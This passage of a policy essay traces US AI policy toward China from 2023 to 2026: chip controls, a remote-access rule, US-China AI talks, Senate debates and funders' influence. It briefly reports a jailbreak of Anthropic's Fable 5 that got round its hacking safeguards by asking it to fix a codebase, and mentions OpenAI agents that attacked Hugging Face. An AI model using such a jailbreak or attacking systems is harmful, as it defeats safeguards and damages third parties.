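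The gap between the best American and Chinese models is harder to interpret. It averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, so the controls did not leave China years behind, but China might have been even closer without them. The controls probably reduced the number of experiments Chinese laboratories could run and the number of customers they could serve. They did less to stop a talented laboratory from concentrating its chips on one excellent model.

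That pattern complicates the safety argument for export controls. The number of copies of a model a country can run matters a great deal for economic or military competition, but a single model is enough for some catastrophes if it can help someone make a pathogen and its weights are free to download.

### Chips for sale, 2025 and 2026

In its last week the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious attempt to turn chip controls into a worldwide system. It would have divided countries into three tiers and limited how many chips most of them could import. It also created the first export category for the weights of advanced models. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a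 law firm's guide to the later rules.

The new administration's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 it required a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to stay below the 2023 limits. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department required, as conditions of sale, that the chips be tested in the United States and that buyers have security procedures, and it capped Chinese sales at half the volume sold to American customers.

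By the 2023 rule's measure of performance, the H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 almost 16,000, more than three times the limit above which the rule required a license. Supporters of the sales used the second objection above to justify them, arguing that Chinese developers who depended on American chips would have less reason to help Huawei improve. But to keep China dependent, the United States has to sell chips good enough that Chinese companies prefer them, and such chips also shorten the delay that the controls are meant to cause.

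Taking a share of the revenue serves neither purpose of the controls, because a chip is just as useful to the Chinese military or a careless laboratory when the US Treasury earns money from the sale. The charge also made it harder to tell allies that the restrictions were purely about security. The conditions on testing and buyers' security came closer to what Matheny had in mind, though the department did not require a way to slow the chips down remotely.

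### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could use a chip without importing it by renting time on a server in Malaysia or Singapore, where the American seller had legally sent the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release of November 15, announced a rule to prevent companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

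As Morrison Foerster explains, a seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers already serving such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. The department also required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips would end up elsewhere, but exempted many American companies operating there.

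"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance across all the chips that a data center or a linked group of data centers provides to these customers. That is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, such a cluster would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule prevents these customers from renting enough compute to train a frontier model of that size. The limit constrains efficient developers less. By the figures in DeepSeek's report, 760 such chips could repeat V3's training in about five months.

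The rule resembles the customer checks that Matheny proposed in April 2023, since data-center operators have to find out who is behind each large customer. But they have to ask where the customer's parent company is based, while Matheny wanted them to screen everyone who trained a large model. The rule therefore does not limit how much computing power a careless laboratory in a friendly country can rent. The bureau said it was concerned about the exploitation of American technology to threaten national security, and the law firm described the rule as part of a longer effort to limit China's ability to develop frontier models for military and civilian purposes. So the stated target had widened since 2022 from the Chinese military to Chinese AI in general, but it still did not include accidents or misuse by anyone else.

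### The ban on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to an American model. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest system on June 9. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that limited what it would do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, and the company gave it only to selected partners. On June 12 the department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both versions.

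The order was the first American export control on specific AI models, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this rule could apply to any staff who used such a model, even indirectly through other software. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

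The government's letter gave no details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the American and British governments and others, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. It argued that no developer could release a new model under the standard the government had applied.

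A senior official gave a different account, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerabilities, which he said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The public evidence does not show who was right about the jailbreak. Anthropic described it in some detail but had an obvious interest in calling it minor, and the government never published its technical case.

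The department lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the terms, Anthropic agreed to tell the government when it found people using its models maliciously, to search for security problems and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

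These terms resemble the safety proposals of 2023 more than any chip rule does. Alstott had told the senators that no part of government had clear authority to stop a model that could get millions of people killed, and he suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security as one agency that could hold that authority. In June 2026 the Commerce Department in effect exercised it under a law meant for trade. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary process for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release.

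Export law was poorly suited to the danger officials had apparently identified. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, but the order was written to restrict only foreigners. It reduced the risk of misuse mainly because Anthropic could not separate customers by nationality, so Americans lost access too. Taken literally, the order also shut out the British government's testers, who had been helping to find flaws in the safeguards. And it kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the model they would have had to repair.

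Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts. Alstott's plan would have met much of this standard, because assessors would have examined the model before release and the developer would have known the procedure in advance.

The November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. The United States dropped its general rule on exporting advanced models five months after blocking access to two specific models. Anthropic's competitors could not tell from either decision what would make the department act against them.

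## Whether to negotiate with Beijing about AI risk

The United States can restrict what China buys and regulate what American laboratories build, but it can't write safety rules for Chinese ones. An accident at a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen, could still harm Americans. In 2023 several writers concluded that Washington had to seek agreements on AI with the Chinese government, much as it had negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons.

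### Three proposals from 2023

In June, the journalist Robert Wright (2023) argued in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* that domestic measures, such as Altman's suggested federal license for the most powerful models, would not be enough. He asked for the broadest change, a shift in foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but toward engagement. He wanted the United States to reverse its slide into a second cold war and draw China into an international effort to guide AI. Wright thought the social disruption AI was almost certain to cause was reason enough to do this, even for readers who doubted the stories of machines taking power.

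Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then led the developer Inflection AI, proposed a set of institutions in *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman 2023). A scientific body, modeled on the UN's climate panel, would assess the risks. A "Geotechnology Stability Board," modeled on the board that monitors the world's banks, would respond to crises and could order the removal of an extremely dangerous model that someone had put online. The United States and China would have a separate arrangement, with limits that a third party would propose and police. Inspectors would check computing hardware, meaning advanced chips and data centers.

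Companies as well as governments would sign, because outside China a handful of companies decided what AI models could do and who could use them. Governments would keep a final veto. Suleyman's company would have been a signatory, and the essay acknowledges that companies might bend the rules to suit themselves.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), published in October, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, asked Biden and Xi to talk privately around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. Formal negotiations would come later, as would an agency like the International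 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. National laws would regulate companies and require them to run stress tests for extreme risks before a release.

Kissinger and Allison rejected the proposed pause in AI development and other sweeping proposals because similar ones had failed in the nuclear era. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to a UN authority if every other country gave up building them, and the Soviet Union refused. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. A series of narrower agreements had worked while the governments that made them went on competing.

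The essays disagree about how much of the world an agreement must cover. Bremmer and Suleyman thought that AI governance was only as good as the worst-governed country or company, since a single escaped model could do enormous damage. By that standard, a deal between Washington and Beijing would fail if a laboratory anywhere else ignored it. For Kissinger and Allison, an agreement could cover fewer countries because, in their view, only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models. That view fits 2023 better than the longer term, because the cost of matching any given model keeps falling.

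Wright's advice also conflicted with Washington's policy. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, an Australian commentary from November 2023, pointed out that the 2022 chip controls were containment in Kennan's sense, because they denied a rival a key technology. Suleyman used "containment" to mean controlling the dangers of AI, which requires China's help.

### Why a training run is harder to count than a missile

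Cold War arms treaties limited objects that the other side could count. So did the New START treaty of 2010, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Limits on AI training would be harder to verify, because the same general-purpose chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a prohibited model the next. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching it being cut up, but a trained model is a file, and a country that deletes it in front of them may have kept a copy.

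Limits on compute also go out of date, whereas a cap of 1,000 missiles means much the same after two years. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 operations would after two years permit a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^26 when the parties signed.

Kissinger and Allison concluded that AI's main advances happen in people's minds and that its use is hard to observe. This is true of algorithms but not of hardware, so Bremmer and Suleyman wanted inspectors to start with the hardware.

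| What to check | How an outsider could check it | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, random inspections | Chips that nobody declared |
| Data centers | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | What the chips are computing |
| Published models | Downloading and testing them | Models the developer keeps to itself |
| Incidents | Reports from victims and developers | Accidents that hurt nobody outside |

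Inspecting chips takes less access than one might expect, because a small sample is enough. Suppose China declared a million chips of the H100's quality and secretly diverted 10,000 of them, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. If inspectors pick chips at random, as CNAS's working paper proposed for catching smugglers, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that *n* checks all miss the diversion is 0.99^*n*. Checking 300 chips would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of exposing it.

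The method fails for chips that were never on the list. By CNAS's middle estimate, smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If those chips were as good as H100s, together they could complete the same training run in about three weeks. A register of American sales would also leave out Huawei's chips. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared data centers, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws only about 14 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial site. Satellite images are much more likely to reveal a cluster ten times that size.

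Published models are the easiest to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and ask it how to make a nerve agent, and American and British government testers did not need Beijing's cooperation to examine Kimi K3. Bremmer and Suleyman had suggested that the two countries work together to build safeguards into open-source models that would stop them from teaching users to make chemical weapons or pandemic pathogens. If China promised to do this, Washington could check within days of a model's release whether it had. The promise would still be weak protection, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

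Such an agreement would also be lopsided. The best Chinese models were mostly open by 2026, while the best American ones were closed, so Chinese testers would depend on access that American companies control. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models and China's access to American models among the issues the two governments have to settle.

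### Agreements that need little trust

Matheny doubted that anyone could check an international pause, and the same doubt applied to any treaty that limited training. The most discouraging precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspections, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States, however, had given up its own offensive program in 1969, which counts against the claim that great powers never forgo such technologies.

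Skeptics also worried that Beijing would sign for prestige, since a general declaration requires little of China and puts it among the countries that write the rules. Others feared that Beijing would use safety talks to seek chips. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from May 2026 advised Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States eases its export controls in return for Chinese promises about AI. Under such a deal, China could use the chips immediately and for years, while the United States would struggle to tell whether the promises had changed anything.

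Advocates replied that useful agreements can be much smaller than a treaty on AI training. Kissinger and Allison recalled that while the United States and the Soviet Union were each seeking superiority, they agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and later banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The two governments also told each other how they kept their weapons away from terrorists and rogue officers, because each could be attacked with a bomb stolen from the other. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* cites the Moscow summit of 1972, where Nixon signed two arms-control agreements with a government he was still competing against.

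The 1963 nuclear test ban shows how negotiators can work around a verification problem. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance.

How much trust an agreement needs depends on what a country loses if it complies and the other side cheats. If the United States caps its training runs and China secretly doesn't, the United States may fall behind. If both countries promise that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and China breaks its promise, the United States has given up nothing, because it never wanted to let a machine decide. China's violation would be dangerous, but the American promise would not add to the danger.

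But agreements of this kind often commit governments only to what they already meant to do. A warning system is more valuable, because it can give a government information it would not otherwise have. It requires no inspectors either, but it does need officials who will admit to a failure while they can still hide it. Drexel and Kelley had found little such candor in China's record on epidemics.

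### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023 and 2024

Nearly three weeks after Kissinger and Allison's essay appeared, China attended the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. It joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration contained no verifiable obligations. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing models before release.

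Skeptics had expected roughly this pattern. But the summit also commissioned an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it. The report came close to the fact-finding body that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, though it lacked the UN's authority.

On November 15 Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. China agreed even though Washington had tightened its chip controls only four weeks earlier. The agreement was a change from earlier years, when, according to Gregory Allen, the Chinese military turned down every American request to discuss military AI.

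The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. According to Brookings, the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Carnegie analysis describes the Chinese delegation as motivated to get the export controls lifted. The worry that Beijing would ask for concessions on chips was therefore justified, but the United States did not agree to them.

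Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a less suspicious explanation of the mismatch. Beijing seemed to regard the AI dialogue as one pillar of a steadier relationship, as earlier climate talks had been, and several Chinese ministries took part in a supporting role. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. Sending diplomats made sense for Beijing's purpose but was a poor choice for Washington's. The advisory group of scientists that Kissinger and Allison had proposed might have helped, because its members could at least have discussed the same subject.

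Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). Neither side can inspect the software in the other's nuclear command system, but the agreement needs little trust because neither gave up anything it wanted. It is useful mainly because officials on both sides can cite a public text if someone later proposes automating a launch decision.

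### Trump and Xi in 2026

The next official round came 28 months after Geneva. Kissinger and Allison had warned that AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations, and in that time AI went from chatbots to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. A Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, and that China was still deciding which ministry's official to send.

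In August Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, worried in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that the leaders' language would undercut the effort. He quoted Trump's remark that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period". Chris McGuire, who had led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, saw less conflict between rivalry and talking. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommended targeted dialogue together with maximum pressure.

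The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Putting AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs made it easier for either side to trade one for the other. Washington had already loosened some chip restrictions, including those on Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. There is no sign that it allowed the H200 sales in exchange for Chinese promises about safety. Trump had announced the sales in December 2025, five months before the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue, and had asked for a share of the revenue in return.

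Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced more concrete results. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the channel but still called the technology artificial intelligence.

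The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these arrangements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

Advocates in 2023 had in mind modest steps such as an incident channel, but a government can report only what it knows. OpenAI did not establish that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack peaked. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials would have had nothing to report during that week, even with a perfect hotline, and might have denied in good faith that Americans were involved. A channel would therefore work much better if laboratories had to monitor their models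 and report accidents quickly to their own governments.

The channel's design was also unfinished. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that an embarrassing accident is too small to report.

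Bessent had set out larger aims for the November dialogue. In a speech on November 10, he said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have brought the talks close to what the American experts wanted to discuss in Geneva.

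The results the leaders announced at Shenzhen on November 19 were more general. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether he meant tests, limits on use or something else. The same day, he rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

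Bessent counted an agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes two versions of it from him. In the broad version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the narrow one, no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each shot, so the broad version could require the United States to change its rules, while the narrow one would not. Both versions go beyond the Lima statement by covering conventional weapons, but neither includes a way to check compliance.

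AsiaOne's report mentions neither an exchange of testing practices nor the opening of the incident channel. If officials made progress on either in private, they had not announced it by the time Bessent returned to Washington.

Xi agreed to the military principle even though new American restrictions on chips and remote computing had come out only days before the meeting. That counts somewhat against the view that Beijing would discuss AI risk only in exchange for chips, though a principle that requires little of China is weak evidence about what it would demand for accepting a more burdensome one. The older chips may also have lost some of their value in bargaining, since Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts still expected the new restrictions to test the détente.

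Skeptics warned in 2023 that Beijing would gain prestige by calling for cooperation. That happened, but Beijing could do it in Shenzhen while conceding little because the American president was refusing global rules. Washington could have tested Xi's sincerity by proposing something specific, such as a shared standard for open-weight models to refuse questions about pathogens. American testers could have checked compliance themselves.

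Doubts about whether an AI agreement could be verified remain untested, because none of the agreements from Bletchley to Shenzhen limits anything an inspector could measure. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

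## Which framing prevailed, and why

By the end of 2026, Trump was discussing AI risk with Xi while rejecting global rules and calling AI a contest that one country would win. Which argument had prevailed in Washington depends on which of three tests one uses.

- *Language.* Which arguments did officials use to explain their AI policy?
- *Action.* What did the government order, forbid or pay for?
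- *Survival.* What remained after the presidency changed parties in January 2025?

The language test is the weakest because officials can adopt a framing's language without acting on it. An executive order shows more commitment, but it may reflect only one president's wishes. A policy that the other party keeps after taking office probably has wider support, although it can also survive because nobody bothers to repeal it.

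The arguments of 2023 supported five general policies, or framings.

- *Slow down.* Halt or delay the most powerful models until people know how to make them safe.
- *Regulate from strength.* Accept some delay, because the American lead is long enough.
- *Compete safely.* Adopt safety rules because they help American companies and the military.
- *Compete first.* Extend the lead over China, and accept safety rules only where they cost little.
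- *Negotiate.* Seek agreements with Beijing on AI risk.

The "regulating from strength" and "competing safely" framings lead to many of the same rules, so only the language test can distinguish them. A senator who says the country is strong enough to bear a rule is making a different argument from one who says the rule will make it stronger.

### Schumer's framework

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, gave the fullest official account of these aims in a speech at CSIS on June 21, 2023 (CSIS, 2023). He called his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stood for security, accountability, protecting democratic foundations, and explainability, meaning that users can find out why an AI system gave a particular answer. He put innovation above all four, saying it "must be our North Star".

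Schumer had two reasons for wanting guardrails, meaning rules on how companies develop, audit and deploy AI. One was that people who think AI is unsafe will slow it down or stop it, which is close to Matheny's case for safety as a competitive advantage. The other was that companies might not add safeguards if their competitors didn't have to, which implies that safeguards can put a company at a disadvantage. A federal rule can solve that problem among American companies but not between the United States and China, and Schumer warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game".

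When his goals conflicted, he tended to protect innovation. He called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge in AI and wanted to require companies to explain their systems' answers in simple terms. But he opposed forcing them to reveal their algorithms, because he thought that would stifle innovation and help America's adversaries.

Schumer mentioned slowing down only to reject it. He urged his audience not to join those who feared AI's power and concluded that "it's better to turn back". The pause letter had asked for much less than that.

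Officials rarely argued that the American lead left room to regulate, because they did not feel that the lead was secure. Schumer said that fall that the United States was ahead but that "the gap is narrowing" (The Hill, *Schumer*). Frank Lucas had told the House Science Committee the same thing in June, citing a Stanford study in which nine of the ten universities that published the most AI papers were Chinese (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Paper counts from universities were a poor measure of the lead in frontier models, since companies built those. Toner, Xiao and Ding had argued, also in June, that the United States was two or three years ahead, but politicians who warned that the lead was shrinking could not easily add that there was time to spare for regulation.

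Negotiation with China had defenders and fierce opponents in 2023. After Altman called for global cooperation on AI safety that June, the journalist Geoffrey Cain (2023) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that anyone who had lived in China would find the idea "mind-boggling", given the AI surveillance system the Communist Party had built. China's surveillance is a good reason to distrust its government, but the United States had signed arms treaties with a Soviet government that also spied on its people.

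### Two forums on December 6, 2023

Schumer then held nine closed forums at which senators questioned executives, researchers and advocates. The last two, held on the same day, covered catastrophic risk in the morning and competition in the afternoon.

According to Axios (2023), the guests at the morning forum included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bourgon ran the institute, a nonprofit that had warned about uncontrollable AI for about two decades. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), Schumer recalled the pause letter and asked "what guardrails, if any," the country needed against long-term harm. He also asked whether other countries would follow if the United States acted to prevent or slow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work.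 Rounds had raised the same objection to the pause at the Senate hearing in April.

*Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) lists four points of agreement from the morning, none of which called for slower development. One was that the country needed enforceable rules to prevent a race to the bottom by "unscrupulous companies". Another was that research on alignment was key to reducing existential risk. Schumer wanted the government to make sure that this research happened quickly and in the United States.

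The points participants agreed on that afternoon all concerned competition. According to *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023), they agreed that American leadership in AI strengthened national security, that keeping it required large investments in defense AI, and that China was the only country able to compete. The risk Schumer described in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) was the danger from adversaries who got ahead.

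Attendees told the Washington Examiner (*‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*) that the afternoon discussion was the more straightforward one. But Flournoy, who had warned in October against both haste and delay, was on the panel, so someone may well have raised the dangers of moving too fast. The points of agreement come from Schumer's summaries of private conversations. Those summaries are better evidence of what he wanted to say in public than of what his guests believed.

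The split schedule made it easy to avoid the question of whether competing harder would make a catastrophe more likely. Schumer's afternoon remarks did not raise it, though in the morning he had asked whether foreign competition would undermine American safety rules.

### The compromise at the end of 2023

By the end of 2023, the US government had restricted chip sales to China, obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, ordered developers to report on their largest models, and begun setting up an institute to test models. It had also signed the Bletchley declaration and agreed to hold talks with Beijing on AI, but it had done nothing to slow American AI development.

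"Lead, with guardrails and chip controls" is therefore a fair description of the position that prevailed over slowing down, in both language and action. But the compromise was lopsided, because the chip rules could stop a company from making a sale, while Executive Order 14110 only required developers to tell the government what they were doing. No American developer had to delay a model or pass a test before releasing it.

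The 2023 debate also did not lead to the chip controls, which Biden's officials had imposed before ChatGPT came out. At most, that year's arguments helped to keep and tighten them.

Congress contributed very little. According to FedScoop, Schumer told reporters in October that participants in the second forum agreed on at least $32 billion in federal funding, citing China as the reason for it. His group's report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, followed in May 2024. More than 150 experts had taken part in the forums, but the report left Senate committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before release, and Congress passed no law requiring such tests.

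### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Existing legal powers | The president acts where a law already allows it, and nothing happens where Congress would have to pass a new one | Chip controls and reporting orders, but no licensing of models |
| Bipartisan agreement on China | Measures against China outlast measures that bind Americans | Most chip rules survived 2025, and the executive order did not |
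| Low cost to American companies | Washington adopts only rules that companies can easily bear | Reporting was cheap, but the chip rules cost Nvidia billions |
| Expert networks and their funders | Policy follows the experts' proposals wherever they have access | The order resembled RAND's proposals, but Congress passed nothing similar |

Existing legal powers explain the form of the compromise well. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let the Commerce Department restrict chips, and the Defense Production Act let Biden demand reports. A mandatory pause or a licensing system would probably have needed a new law. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed licensing in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. Legal powers don't explain why a president chooses to use them, however. They also can't explain why Trump cancelled Biden's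 order but kept most of the chip rules, since both were executive actions that a successor could cancel.

Agreement on China explains that difference better. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and few domestic rules on technology could have won such a majority. This agreement also made the pause hard to defend, because opponents could ask what China would do in the meantime. The agreement does less to explain why Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China much better chips.

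The cost to companies helps explain which framing prevailed. The industry welcomed Schumer's framework, which did not yet require anything of it. CCIA (2023), a lobbying group for large technology companies, praised his recognition of "the need to balance innovation, competition, and safety", and TechNet, a network of technology executives, said that America had to lead because China was trying to win. The chip export controls, by contrast, cost companies money. In April 2025 Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion from the restriction on its H20 chip, and its chief executive campaigned against the controls. The cost to companies did not stop Washington from adopting the controls, but it probably helped weaken them.

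### The fellows and the funders

Politico offered a less flattering explanation in two investigations in late 2023. Both concerned Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had long treated AI as a possible catastrophic risk and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The October investigation found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that Schumer's three partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had such a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks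 and away from rules that would immediately restrict technology companies. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write AI laws. Horizon replied that its program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI.

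In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order, especially for the section that required reports on large models. Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the investigation's main claims in a letter to Matheny (2024). A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News Digital (reposted by *Election 2024 Countdown*) that Matheny himself had "no role" and that its researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. These accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since RAND could have written substantial drafts at officials' request.

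Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists an October 2023 gift of $10.5 million to RAND in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) and another of $5.5 million in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Matheny could spend both as he chose. Part of the larger gift paid for a new center on China studies, so the same donors supported research on both worries that analysts were trying to reconcile.

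The reporting threshold in Biden's order strongly suggests that RAND's ideas reached the White House. In June 2023 Matheny told the House Science Committee that companies should report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and the order used the same number four months later. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate that September. This is an exaggeration, because Alstott had wanted a government body that could stop an unsafe model, and the order did not create one.

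Cruz also cited Matheny's seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But he was still a trustee when Biden signed the order, so critics had a fair reason to ask for more disclosure.

The controversy also reached the new testing institute. In December 2023 the House Science Committee questioned how the National Institute of Standards and Technology was choosing AI safety research and how groups like RAND might influence it, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

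The network only partly explains the outcome. It had fellows in the offices that led the Senate's work on AI, yet the Senate passed no law on frontier models. Rounds had led the case against the pause in April, and nothing suggests that having a fellow on his staff changed his mind. Matheny had worried about dangerous technologies since well before these gifts, as his IARPA checklist shows. The network best explains the form of the executive order. The White House wanted to act, few officials knew the subject well, and the network supplied detailed proposals.

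### Buchanan's account

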